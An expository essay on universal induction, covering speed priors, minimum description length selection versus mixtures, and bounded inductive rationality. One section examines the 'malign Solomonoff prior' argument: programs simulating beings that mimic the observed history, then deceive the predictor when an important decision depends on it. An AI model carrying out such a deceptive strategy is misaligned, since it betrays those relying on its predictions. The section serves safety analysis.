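Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses Putnam's recipe to show that a short predictor can't learn every sequence that much longer programs can generate. If the recipe adds 200 bits of code to the predictor, then a 5,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence that has a program of at most 5,200 bits. By the same reasoning, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must itself be at least about 999,800 bits long.

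Some predictors are only slightly longer than this minimum. To cover all sequences with programs of up to n bits, the predictor stores the number of such programs that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed one more bit than the history contains. Once the history is long enough, these must be the programs that print forever, and the predictor uses the first one that matches the history to predict the next bit. For n = 100, the stored number takes about 115 bits. But no algorithm can calculate this number for every n, for much the same reason that none can produce the digits of Ω.

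Once n is large enough, no one can prove that such a predictor works. The argument is the same as for Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, except that the program searches for a provably successful predictor instead of a provably complex string. This program would give the predictor a short description, but the previous result shows that no such predictor can have a description much shorter than n bits. Legg estimates that these proofs become impossible when n is on the order of 1,000 bits.

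The difficulty of finding powerful predictors mathematically comes entirely from sequences that are slow to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that, after n observations, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It provably learns every sequence that some program can print, reaching the n-th bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all but finitely many n. At n = 100, this limit is more than 10^30 steps. Legg concludes that we can't discover extremely powerful predictors through mathematics, so their development must become mainly experimental. That seems too strong for predictors that people would want to use.

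Putnam's recipe defeats this predictor too, but only with a sequence that takes longer to compute than the predictor's time limit allows. The recipe has to run the predictor, which takes up to about 2^(2n+2) steps for each bit after n observations. After ten observations that is up to about four million steps, while the limit for sequences that the predictor is guaranteed to learn is about a thousand.

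### Matching the methods that are available

Defenders of universal induction can give up on learning every sequence and ask only that a learner do about as well as any method someone could have used instead. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, that it need not always succeed as long as it succeeds whenever any method would. This weaker requirement also doesn't assume that nature is computable. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly ask a learner to match only the methods accessible to it.

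The reply works for a fixed list of methods. By the earlier bound for mixtures, a learner that averages 1,000 predictors with equal weights loses at most about 10 bits more than the best of them. If all the predictors are computable, the average is too, and computing it takes roughly their combined running time.

It fails for computable learners if "available" covers every predictor that anyone could write. For any computable learner, a rival can run the learner's program and assign probability 1 to whichever bit the learner rates less likely. On the sequence from Putnam's recipe, the rival loses nothing, while the learner loses at least one bit per observation. Anyone with the learner's code can write the rival by adding a few lines, without knowing the future. The rival is therefore accessible in the sense of Ebtekar and colleagues, who count a learner's own code among the things it can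 look up. Their theorem still holds because it concerns the uncomputable mixture, which no rival can run.

Adding the rival to the list lets the learner succeed on that sequence, but the result is a new learner with a new rival. Each rival must be slower than its learner, because it runs the learner's calculation before each prediction. A weaker guarantee is therefore still possible. A computable learner can match all methods that are short enough and much faster than it is, as Vovk's predictor does for suitable limits.

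The remaining gap matters more when the observations come from an opponent than when they come from something like the weather, which doesn't respond to the learner's predictions. An opponent in a guessing game might run a copy of the learner's program and do the opposite of what it predicts, and could do so in polynomial time if the learner runs in polynomial time. The learner can avoid losing every round by randomizing its guesses, but as Legg points out, an opponent who calculates the learner's probabilities can still keep it from doing noticeably better than chance.

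## Whether slow explanations deserve less belief

A learner with limited time has to neglect slow programs, but it can do so without believing them less. The two programs in the earlier example both reproduce a history, but one is 20 bits shorter and takes 2^30 times as long to run. If they disagree about the next observation, weighting them by length alone favors the slow program by about a million to one. Then dividing each weight by the program's running time favors the fast program by about a thousand to one.

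Suppose someone offers to run the slow program for the agent, using none of the agent's own computing resources. If running time matters only because it uses up those resources, the agent should bet on whatever the slow program predicts. But if running time is evidence against a hypothesis, the agent should still bet on the fast program. The two views are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same behavior when computing resources are scarce.

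### The argument from a computed universe

Schmidhuber treats running time as evidence. His argument begins with computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's thesis that a deterministic computation produces the whole universe, perhaps on a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. This assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities of observations be computable and allows for real chance.

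Schmidhuber reasons that if a machine generates our observations, it plausibly has limited resources, so data that are hard to compute should be rare. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

Several predictions about physics follow. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times its current age is at most about 2^(-n), so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years is less than one in a thousand. Apparent randomness must come from a fast pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Such a program might govern neutron decay and the results of measurements on entangled particles, which are correlated even at a distance. Large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would require too much computation from whatever is running the universe.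 Schmidhuber repeated the predictions about the universe's age and quantum computers in a piece for Serious Science.

Nearly all of this argument depends on the postulate, and there is little evidence for it. Even if a machine does compute our universe, we know nothing about what computing resources it has. A limited machine also doesn't imply this particular formula, since a total of 1/t² or 1/log t would make slow data rare too. Schmidhuber partly concedes a further weakness: finding the generator would confirm the prediction about randomness, but no failed search of any fixed length would refute it. He suggests that the evidence is missing mainly because few people have looked.

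### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber turned the postulate into a prior, which Filan and colleagues call S_Fast. We can define it with coin flips. The machine starts with a time allowance of one step. Whenever it has used up its allowance, it flips a coin, doubling the allowance on heads and quitting on tails. Whenever it needs another bit of program, it flips a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

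Suppose the machine is to run a particular 7-bit program for 16 steps. Seven flips must produce the right bits, four must double the allowance to reach 16, and seven more must double it to offset the halving that comes with each bit. All 18 flips must come out right, so the probability is about 2^(-18). In general, a program p that prints x in t steps contributes about 2^(-2|p|)/t. The program's length counts twice because each bit takes one flip to choose and another to restore the allowance.

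Filan and colleagues proposed a simpler variant, S_Kt, in which length counts once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|)/t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x

Each program's penalty, measured in bits, is the total that Kt complexity minimizes. The time-charged search used this total only to select a program, but here it determines how much the agent believes each program.

For the three programs in the earlier eight-observation example, the penalties in bits are as follows:

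| Program | Penalty under S_Kt | Approximate penalty under S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits, 16 steps | 11 | 18 |
| Lookup table, 12 bits, 8 steps | 15 | 27 |
| 4 bits, 10,000 steps | 17.3 | 21.3 |

Despite its name, S_Fast penalizes running time less, relative to length, than S_Kt does. One extra bit of length carries the same penalty as doubling the running time under S_Kt, and as quadrupling it under S_Fast, so S_Fast ranks the slow 4-bit program above the table.

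Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. It is enough to add up the weights of the strings that no program can print within t steps but whose shorter prefixes can all be printed in that time. Every other string that needs more than t steps extends one of these.

1. Every program that prints one of these strings takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(-|p|)/t.
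2. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so none of the programs that print them is the beginning of another either.
3. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(-|p|) for these programs sum to at most 1.
4. The total weight is therefore at most 1/t.

All strings that need more than a million steps share at most a millionth of the prior. Slow programs also lose influence as the history grows. If a 20-bit program prints n observations in n steps, then all programs that need at least n² steps have a combined weight of at most 2^20/n times that program's. After a billion observations, this bound is about a thousandth.

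A similar calculation shows that the two priors give very different weights to random strings. By the earlier counting argument, more than 99.9 percent of all possible records of 1,000 coin flips have no program shorter than 990 bits. Under S_Fast, each program p that prints one of these strings has a weight of at most about 2^(-990) times 2^(-|p|). The factors 2^(-|p|) sum to at most 1, so the strings together have a weight of at most about 2^(-990). Under S_Kt, their total weight is about a thousandth, reduced by a fixed factor for the instruction to copy stored bits.

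An agent that uses S_Fast as its prior is therefore almost certain that it will never see a long record without a pattern. This is Schmidhuber's prediction about randomness, and it comes from penalizing program length twice, not from penalizing computation time. An agent can use S_Kt without ruling out randomness in advance.

### What the priors can learn

Filan and colleagues were the first to prove general guarantees for predictions from speed priors. The simplest case is a deterministic sequence. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n observations in n² steps. After a million observations, its time penalty is about 40 bits, so S_Kt gives the history a weight of at least 2^(-140). Each time the agent predicts the wrong bit, the correct bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the history's weight falls by at least half. The agent can therefore make at most 140 errors in a million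 predictions, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's mixture. Doubling the length of the history raises the limit by only two errors.

The same reasoning applies to every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n. For these sequences, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n. S_Fast has a similar guarantee, with a limit of roughly 240 errors in this example because the program's length counts twice.

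For random sources, Filan and colleagues compare the agent with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. They require the source to be estimable in polynomial time, so some polynomial-time program must calculate the probability of any history to within a constant factor. If L is the informed predictor's expected loss over n observations, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, the agent using S_Kt loses at most this much more:

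2D + 2√(L × D)

Here D grows at most in proportion to log n, with a constant that depends on the source. Suppose D equals the natural logarithm of n, and the informed predictor makes 200,000 errors in a million predictions. Then D is about 13.8, and the agent makes at most about 3,350 more errors, an increase of less than 2 percent. Since L can't exceed n, the extra loss is at most on the order of √(n log n), so the extra loss per prediction approaches zero as n grows.

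The proof uses a decoder like those in data compression. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible history, with widths equal to their probabilities. The input bits narrow an interval on this line, and the decoder prints a history once the interval lies inside that history's segment. A history with probability 1/8 needs at most five input bits, three for the width of its segment and up to two more because the intervals may not line up with it. So every history has a program that runs in polynomial time and is a fixed number of bits longer than its fit penalty. S_Kt therefore gives the history at least its true probability divided by a polynomial, and the logarithm of that polynomial gives D.

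With S_Fast, the doubled length means that the proof guarantees a weight of only about the square of the true probability. For 1,000 fair coin flips, the true probability is 2^(-1000), but the guaranteed weight is about 2^(-2000). The gap grows by one bit per observation, and the resulting limit on errors is higher than the number of observations. Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast doesn't predict random sources well, but they left the question open, and it still appears to be.

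A rough calculation supports their suspicion. Suppose 80 percent of the observations are 1s, so the odds of a 1 are four to one. If decoder-type programs dominate the sum, S_Fast squares these odds to sixteen to one and gives the next 1 a probability of about 94 percent. This overestimate would hurt an agent that bets at sixteen to one, but not one that only has to predict which observation is more likely.

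The result for S_Kt is a good reason to use it, because the agent doesn't have to choose a polynomial in advance, which Vovk's predictor requires. The result shows that an agent can penalize slow hypotheses with little loss of accuracy when the truth is fast, but not that slow hypotheses are less likely to be true. If the correct program takes 2^n steps for n observations, its time penalty is n bits, and the guarantee allows an error at every step. As Filan and colleagues point out, even a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and so learns nothing, gives an n-bit history at least 2^(-n) times its true probability.

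### The test from quantum computers

Schmidhuber's prediction about quantum computing is the easiest of the set to test. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. The general method for simulating 50 qubits on an ordinary computer tracks 2^50 numbers, about 10^15, and each further qubit doubles the work.

In December 2024, Google reported results from Willow, a 105-qubit processor. The error rate of stored information fell by about half each time the engineers enlarged the group of qubits protecting it. Error correction has to work this way for large machines to be reliable. Willow also finished a benchmark calculation in under five minutes that Google estimated would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10^25 years. Such estimates can shrink. After Google made a similar claim for a 53-qubit processor in 2019, other researchers found much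 faster ways to do the calculation on ordinary computers.

These results count against the prediction, because the expected trouble hasn't appeared at a size where simulation already takes a great deal of computation. They don't refute it, because a hundred qubits is not large-scale quantum computing. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* proposes using a speed prior with quantum algorithms, limiting programs to a fixed length and n² steps. The hardware for this project won't scale if Schmidhuber's prior is right about physics.

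 That 2020 introduction concedes that, with these limits, nothing guarantees convergence to the full speed prior.

For an agent that believes S_Kt, simulating 50 qubits in 2^50 steps carries a penalty of 50 bits, so the correct quantum model starts with about 10^15 times less weight than it would have on length alone. The model can make up this penalty quickly. Suppose a quantum device answers yes-or-no questions, and no fast program can predict the answers better than a coin flip. The quantum model gains one bit on the coin-flip model with every answer, so it catches up after a little more than 50 answers, plus one for each bit by which its code is longer. Even Google's estimate of 10^25 years for a classical simulation, on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second, corresponds to a penalty of only about 168 bits.

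The objection is much stronger when the hypothesis is a theory of everything around the agent. An exact simulation of a million interacting qubits could incur a runtime penalty of a million bits, and a small object contains far more particles than that. The agent may never make enough observations to outweigh the penalty, so it would keep preferring faster approximations forever. Using approximations to save computation is sensible, and chemists do much the same, but this agent would also be nearly certain that the exact theory is false, only because it is hard to simulate on an ordinary computer.

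### Whose computer sets the charge?

If a quantum reference machine simulates the 50 qubits in 4,096 steps, the penalty for running time is 12 bits instead of 50, and the difference grows with every added qubit. Ordinary machines differ less from one another. A machine that squares every running time doubles the penalty, but for a polynomial-time program the penalty still grows only with log n, so the guarantees for S_Kt hold with larger constants.

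This dependence seems to me less of a problem if running time is only a cost.

The right machine is then the one the agent owns, and an agent that buys a quantum processor should lower its penalties on running time to match. But buying a processor gives the agent no evidence about how the universe works. Anyone who treats running time as evidence has to specify which machine the universe runs on. If they choose a quantum machine because physics looks quantum, they are no longer trying to predict physics from the prior.

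Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ran into a related difficulty in *Agents and Devices*. They wanted to calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent, described by the goal it pursues, rather than a device, described by a rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. For a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal numbers.

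Under a length prior, an agent's description as a device is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of a general interpreter, which the device can use to work out the best action for any goal. Orseau and colleagues note that a speed prior greatly weakens this guarantee, because it also penalizes the device description for the interpreter's running time. Their scheme does not penalize agent descriptions for the same planning calculation, so everything may look like an agent if every device can also be described as one.

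They suggest compensating by counting the length of an agent's goal twice. This might restore the balance, but it is a manual correction. The example shows how a time penalty can make the answer to a factual question depend on which calculations are counted. The probability that a stone has goals shouldn't depend on whose calculation the observer forgot to include in the penalty.

### Patterns that take a long time to find

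The earlier lookup-table examples showed that a time charge can favor stored data over a short, slow program. A logarithmic charge rarely does so for computations that anyone could carry out, provided the history is long and the program is much shorter than the table. Suppose a 200-bit program generates a history of 1,000 patternless-looking bits, and a lookup table for that history totals about 1,040 bits. Under S_Kt, the table outweighs the program only if the program needs more than about 2^840 steps. Even a computation of 10^120 steps adds only 399 bits.

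Penalizing slow programs has a larger effect on whether an agent expects to find them at all. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) studied this in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* by tracking the time-bounded complexity K^t(x) as the time limit t rises. K^t(x) drops whenever a higher limit allows a shorter program. They asked how likely another drop is, given everything observed so far.

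Whether slow explanations deserve less belief depends on the prior from which the string is drawn. Under a version of Solomonoff's prior, the chance of another drop halves with each unit of stagnation, apart from a factor that depends on the string's length. The units follow a scale of busy beaver numbers, so moving from 10 to 11 raises the time limit from the longest run of any halting 10-bit program to that of any halting 11-bit program. After ten units without progress, the chance has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, but it is not zero. Under S_Fast, the chance is approximately zero from the start.

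An agent that believes S_Fast should therefore regard its current best compression as final. It would then have no reason to look for a deeper pattern, so it would be unlikely to find out if it was wrong. An agent that limits its computation but doesn't treat slowness as evidence against an explanation can think a deeper pattern probably exists, decide that the search would take too long, and return to it when computers improve.

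Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the extreme result is partly an artifact of busy beaver running times, which grow so fast that even their logarithms overwhelm everything else. They also tested three simple kinds of universal computer, running each program for up to 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs on string-rewriting systems, 34 million on Rule 110, a one-dimensional grid of cells, and 2.3 billion in the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In all three, recent progress made further progress more likely, and the speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory.

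The speed prior differed least from Solomonoff's on Rule 110, where every program needs a warm-up period and none is very fast. The limit of 100,000 steps also kept the differences small in all the experiments. Since log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6, the time penalty could not exceed 17 bits for any program.

### Programs that contain reasoning agents

Some researchers want to penalize slow programs for a different reason, which is safety. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a LessWrong post that develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, points out that a length prior favors short programs, and a short program can simulate an entire universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings work out that someone elsewhere predicts with Solomonoff's prior, they have a motive to influence the predictions. They could make their program's output match the history until an important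 decision depends on the prediction, and then change the output.

The program doesn't need instructions to deceive anyone, because the beings in its universe come up with the plan themselves. The post estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a suitable universe, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output, and that the data behind an important decision would take a million bytes or more. If these guesses are roughly right, the program could be short compared with the data the beings would have to predict.

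Computation time already matters in this story, because the beings have to simulate other universes to know what to output, and they might decide that those resources are better used for something else. According to the post, however, the resources needed are relatively fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and beings in a universe with plenty of computing power would find it easy to simulate simpler ones.

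A speed prior would directly penalize the program for all this computation. Another program could run whatever method the beings use to make accurate predictions without first simulating the evolution of life, which would make it much faster. It would also skip the time the beings spend deciding when to deceive.

However, the faster program has to contain the prediction method, which may be long, while the program for a universe that gives rise to the method's inventors may be short. A logarithmic penalty on running time does little to offset this. If the simulation takes 2^200 steps (about 10^60), its penalty is 200 bits, or 25 bytes. The simulation is still preferred if writing out the method directly takes more than 25 extra bytes. If the beings' scheming doubles the running time, the penalty grows by only one bit.

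A much stronger penalty on running time would exclude them. If each step multiplied a program's weight by 0.999, a program that runs for 10^15 steps would lose about 1.4 trillion bits, compared with 50 under S_Kt. But a faithful simulation of the physics around the agent would lose just as much. The remaining programs would be fast approximations, and one of them could be a reasoning program written directly in the machine's language. Such a program would not need to simulate evolution, and it might have goals of its own.

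Such a reasoner might still be at a disadvantage, because general-purpose machinery is usually slower than a program built for one task. If it has to run its prediction method through an interpreter that is a thousand times slower, S_Kt penalizes it by about 10 extra bits. But on some universal machines, a program can write new code and hand control to it at full speed, which avoids almost all of this penalty.

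The designer also has to penalize every step of computation. If the penalty covers only the steps taken after the agent begins to act, a program can simulate its universe beforehand, store the predictions in a table and look them up quickly later. S_Kt prevents this by counting from the first step, but its penalty is too mild to rule out a simulated civilization.

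## Choosing one program or averaging over many

An agent can predict with the highest-scoring program alone or with a mixture of programs. Both methods use the same scores, but an agent that selects one program can make far more errors before it learns.

### Twenty errors or a million

Suppose all the hypotheses are deterministic, every observation is 0 or 1, and the program that generates the observations is 20 bits long. A mixture that predicts whichever bit it assigns the higher probability will make at most 20 errors, however long the history gets. As with the earlier error limits, each error adds at least one bit to the mixture's total loss, which can't exceed the true program's length.

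Selection has a much weaker guarantee because each error is sure to eliminate only one program, as with the predictor that always used the first match on its list. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^20 programs can have a weight of 2^(-20) or more. One of them is the true program, so the agent may have to eliminate the other 1,048,575 first, making one error for each.

*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example that can reach this limit. Take 2^20 programs with equal weights. The true one prints 1s forever. Each rival prints 1s for a while and then 0s forever, and every rival switches at a different step. So at each step, exactly one of the remaining rivals predicts a 0. If the agent breaks ties in favor of that rival, it will be wrong 1,048,575 times in a row. The mixture gives 0 a probability of only about one in a million at first, and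 it keeps predicting 1 until a single rival is left. The two remaining predictions then have equal weight, so the mixture can make an error only at that step.

The selecting agent would predict well if its rule for breaking ties happened to pick the right program. But suppose it instead compares the best program for the history followed by 0 with the best program for the history followed by 1, as the time-charged agent did earlier. The two programs always have equal scores in this example, so the agent gives each bit a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit at each of the 1,048,575 steps, while the mixture loses 20 bits in total.

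A million errors is the worst case, and this example of it is contrived. In any ordinary language, "print 1s forever" is much shorter than "print 700,000 1s and then 0s", so it would have a larger weight and selection would find it quickly.

Penalizing computation time can weaken the guarantee further. If the true program takes n steps to print n observations, the guarantee stays the same, because a rival also needs at least n steps and can outrank the true program only if it has 20 bits or fewer. But if the true program takes n² steps, faster rivals up to log₂ n bits longer can outrank it, as described earlier. The number of possible rivals then grows in proportion to n, so counting them no longer gives a useful limit on the errors.

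### The gap for probabilistic programs

Statisticians call selection by total length and fit penalty the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Poland and Hutter proved general results about how well it predicts. They assume that the true source is among the hypotheses, with prior weight w. At each step they take the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible observation, square these differences and add them up. The limits on the expected total over an endless history are as follows:

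| Method | Limit on the total squared error | For w = 2^(-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Best program for each possible next observation, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,048,590 |
| Best program for the history alone | 21/w | About 22 million |

With two possible observations, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total. The mixture can therefore be off by that much at about 700 steps on average, while the limit for selecting one program allows about a billion steps. Each extra bit in the true program adds 0.7 to the mixture's limit but doubles the limits for selection.

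All three limits are finite, so with probability 1 the predictions of each method converge to the true probabilities. This is a strong result for selection because it allows the observations to depend on the past in any way. However, it requires fixed prior weights, so it applies to Hibbard's loop programs, where an agent can find the best program by a finite search, but not to a score that changes with running time.

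A large total error isn't always harmful. Suppose the true coin is fair and the other hypotheses are coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as biased as the one before. With about a million such coins and equal weights, selection's total squared error is at least about 12,000, compared with at most 13.9 for the mixture. But Poland and Hutter point out that this error is spread over a very long time. The squared error on the nth flip falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so after 10,000 flips the prediction is off by about one percentage point, which they call tolerable in practice. The example with the million switching programs is worse because its errors stay large until the last competing program is ruled out.

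Selecting one program can also make an agent badly overconfident early on. Suppose there are two hypotheses with equal weights, a fair coin and a source that always produces 0. If the first observation is a 0, the second hypothesis has twice the score of the first, and an agent that predicts with it alone gives a 1 no chance at all. If the source is a fair coin, a 1 follows half the time, and the agent's loss in bits is then infinite. The mixture gives a 1 a probability of 1/6, so its loss is only 2.6 bits. The difference matters little to an agent that only has to name the more likely observation, but an agent that bets everything it owns on a 0 would lose it all if a 1 followed.

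*Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, an earlier and shorter paper by Poland and Hutter, applies these results to all programs on a universal machine, including those that may never finish. Solomonoff's mixture is then one of the hypotheses, so the highest score for any history is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the mixture gives it. A single program in a smaller class can also average a thousand predictors internally, so whether an agent has chosen one hypothesis or many depends partly on what its language can express briefly.

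### When the most likely program is the true one

An agent can predict well without having found the true program. Suppose the true program always outputs 0 and has a prior weight of 1/8. A rival program with weight 7/8 assigns probability 2^(-t) to observation t being a 1. On an endless run of 0s, the rival's likelihood never falls below about 0.288, so its score (prior weight times likelihood) stays above 0.25, while the true program's stays at 0.125. The agent keeps the wrong program forever, though its predictions soon become almost perfect. Poland and Hutter also constructed pairs of programs whose scores overtake each other forever while the predictions of both approach the truth.

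Hibbard asks when the most likely loop program is the true one, and first describes ways it may not be. In one harmless case, a shorter program gives every history exactly the same probability as the true one, so the agent always prefers the shorter program. An unlucky start can also mislead the agent permanently. For example, a machine might have a 1/1,000 chance of breaking when first switched on. If it breaks, it outputs 0 forever. Otherwise it outputs fair coin flips. When it breaks, the program "always 0" has a likelihood of 1, while the correct description has a likelihood of about 1/1,000 and is also longer. No later observation can reverse this ranking, so even with unlimited data, the probability that the agent selects the true program can't exceed 0.999.

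The agent in this example has a wrong theory of the machine but predicts it correctly, as we would expect from the convergence theorem. The error would matter only if the agent had to predict a second machine of the same type.

Hibbard then shows that only finitely many rivals matter. On any history where a rival outscores the true program, the true program's likelihood is less than the rival's likelihood times the ratio of the rival's prior weight to the true program's. For a fixed sequence of actions, the rival's likelihoods over all histories of the same length add up to 1. The true program therefore produces such a history with a probability no greater than the ratio of the weights. If the true program has 20 bits and the rival has 30, this bound is 2^(-10), or less than one in a thousand.

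Since all the weights add up to at most 1, the agent's designer could choose a finite list of programs so that the rest have a total weight of less than 2^(-30). The chance that any of the rest outranks a 20-bit true program at a given time is then also less than one in a thousand. Poland and Hutter's proof gives the same limit for the chance that any of them ever does.

For a rival on the finite list, Hibbard looks for a statistic that converges to different values under the rival and the true program. Suppose the true program gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and an equally long rival gives it with probability 0.7. The statistic can be the fraction of 1s. After 10,000 observations, the midpoint of 0.75 is more than ten standard deviations from what either program predicts. By Hibbard's argument, the chance that the rival ranks above the true program is then below 2 percent and approaches zero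 as the history grows.

For programs with internal states, the useful statistics are the frequencies of short patterns in the history. If the agent chooses a or b at random, Hibbard's two-state program from earlier is in its starting state 4/7 of the time in the long run and outputs a 1 at 45 percent of the steps. The memoryless program predicts 80 percent, so it loses if the two-state program is the true one.

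These frequencies must settle on the same values no matter how the history began. They do if the program has exactly one group of states that it can move around in but never leave. The two-state program has one such group, made up of both its states. The machine that may break on the first day has two, working and broken, so its long-run behavior depends on its first step. Hibbard proves that if the true program and all the candidates each have a single group of this kind, any program that keeps a real chance of being selected must produce every short pattern as often as the true program does. The selected model therefore comes to behave very much like the true program, though it may never be the same program.

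The main weakness of this analysis is that it treats the agent's actions as random. A car that always turns left at a certain junction collects no evidence about the road to the right, so its history can never distinguish two programs that differ only in their predictions about that road. The analysis also gives no general estimate of how long the history has to be.

### Better scores with worse models

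An agent that runs out of time has to use its incumbent. According to Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, a new incumbent has a higher score than the last but is not always a better model.

Adriaans and Vitányi treat a model as a set of possible data strings. A two-part description consists of a program that prints the set, followed by enough bits to pick out the actual data. If the set has 2^500 members, picking one takes 500 bits, which corresponds to the fit penalty used so far. A model fits well if the data look like a typical member of its set. If the data have a regularity that most members lack, they can be picked out with fewer bits. Adriaans and Vitányi measure how poor the fit is by the number of bits this would save.

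Suppose a string consists of 500 patternless bits followed by an exact copy of them. The right model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings whose second half repeats the first. A 50-bit program could print this set, but the search has so far found only a 450-bit one. Picking the data out of the set takes another 500 bits, so the total is 950. The search then finds a 60-bit program for a cruder model, in which only the last quarter of the string has to repeat an earlier part. Picking the data out of this larger set takes 750 bits, so the total is 810 and the agent switches. The new model misses half the pattern and fits the data about 250 bits worse. The agent will return to the right model only when it finds the 50-bit program, which brings the total down to 550.

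The trouble comes from the 400 bits that the clumsy program wastes. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a new incumbent must fit better if it lowers the total by more than this waste plus a small margin, about 100 bits for a string of this length. In the example, the total fell by only 140 bits. An agent can't check this condition in general, because measuring the waste requires the Kolmogorov complexity of the model.

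Each improvement in the total does lower the limit on how bad the fit can be. In the example, the limit falls from about 450 bits to about 310, even as the actual fit gets worse. The model with the lowest total is also nearly the best-fitting one, so the result is an objection only to trusting a model found before the agent completes its search. The problem also occurs in computable searches. Adriaans and Vitányi found it again with a computable code for learning simple automata from examples.

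### Early tests in small mazes

These theorems are about prediction, but an agent also has to act. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran some of the first experiments comparing selection with averaging for agents that act. Their software, AIXIjs, placed agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. One tile contained a dispenser worth 100 points. The agent lost one point for each move across an empty tile and ten for bumping into a wall. It could see only whether the four neighboring tiles were walls. It knew the maze's layout but not the dispenser's location, so it had one hypothesis per tile.

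The MDL agent acted as if the simplest hypothesis it had not yet ruled out were true, and moved to the next one when that hypothesis failed. The programs for these hypotheses differ in only one number, so program length could not rank them. The experimenters ranked them by the tile's position, row by row from the corner where the agent started. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, the MDL agent scored much higher than an agent that averaged over all the hypotheses with equal weights.

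This result is only weak evidence for selection itself. The MDL agent ranked nearby tiles first, while the averaging agent gave distant tiles equal weight and often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching near the start. The comparison did not include an averaging agent with the MDL agent's ranking as its prior. A maze like this also gives averaging little advantage, because a visit to an empty tile eliminates only that tile under either method. In the earlier example with 20 errors, the mixture did well because each error eliminated at least half of the remaining weight.

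Another agent in the same experiments drew one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acted on it for several steps before drawing again. It did worse than the averaging agent when both could simulate the same number of plans. The gap narrowed when both had the same computing time, since planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with a hundred. It did worse partly because the agents planned only six steps ahead, so it could not use a hypothesis that put the dispenser farther away. The experiments are mainly of historical interest because they used only a hundred hypotheses and such short plans.

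### Letting programs bid for control

An agent doesn't have to rank programs by how well they explain the history. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, let programs compete for control of the agent's decisions. At each step the agent chooses from a finite list of options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Each competing program recommends an option and promises a reward for it, but it doesn't have to predict anything else. The agent holds an auction at every step:

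1. Each program bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. The agent gives programs a small allowance.

Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and the other pays the value, 0 or 1, of a binary digit of π too far along for the agent to calculate. A program that recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6 breaks even whenever it wins. A program that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 receives about 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.4 each time it wins. Once its money is gone, it can win again only after it has saved more than 0.6 from its allowance. This happens less and less often, so the agent takes the sure payment nearly all the time.

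The allowance also keeps the number of active programs finite. All programs start with nothing, and a program with no money can't outbid anyone, so the agent doesn't have to run it. In one scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, program number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, but only if i is less than n. By round 1,000, fewer than 1,000 programs have received anything. Every program eventually joins the auction, and its total allowance grows without limit, so a run of bad luck can't exclude it permanently.

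The resulting agent has two properties that together define bounded inductive rationality. In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a program keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the total shortfall between the program's promises and its rewards keeps growing. So if some option is guaranteed to give a reward of at least 0.6, and a fast program can identify it, the agent will receive at least 0.6 per round on average in the long run. The same is true if the option's rewards average 0.6 but vary in a way that the agent cannot predict. Unlike Poland and Hutter's theorems, these results don't require any of the programs to be a true description of the environment.

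The guarantee also holds when the environment contains a copy of the agent. Suppose option a gives a reward of 0.5, while option b gives 1 if the agent's program would choose a, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would have to know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. The auction avoids this contradiction because it uses only rewards that the agent has received. Option b gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take a.

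The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the programs it covers. It can't run in the same amount of time, for a reason similar to Putnam's argument. If it could, one of the programs could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that program, even though it would be required to.

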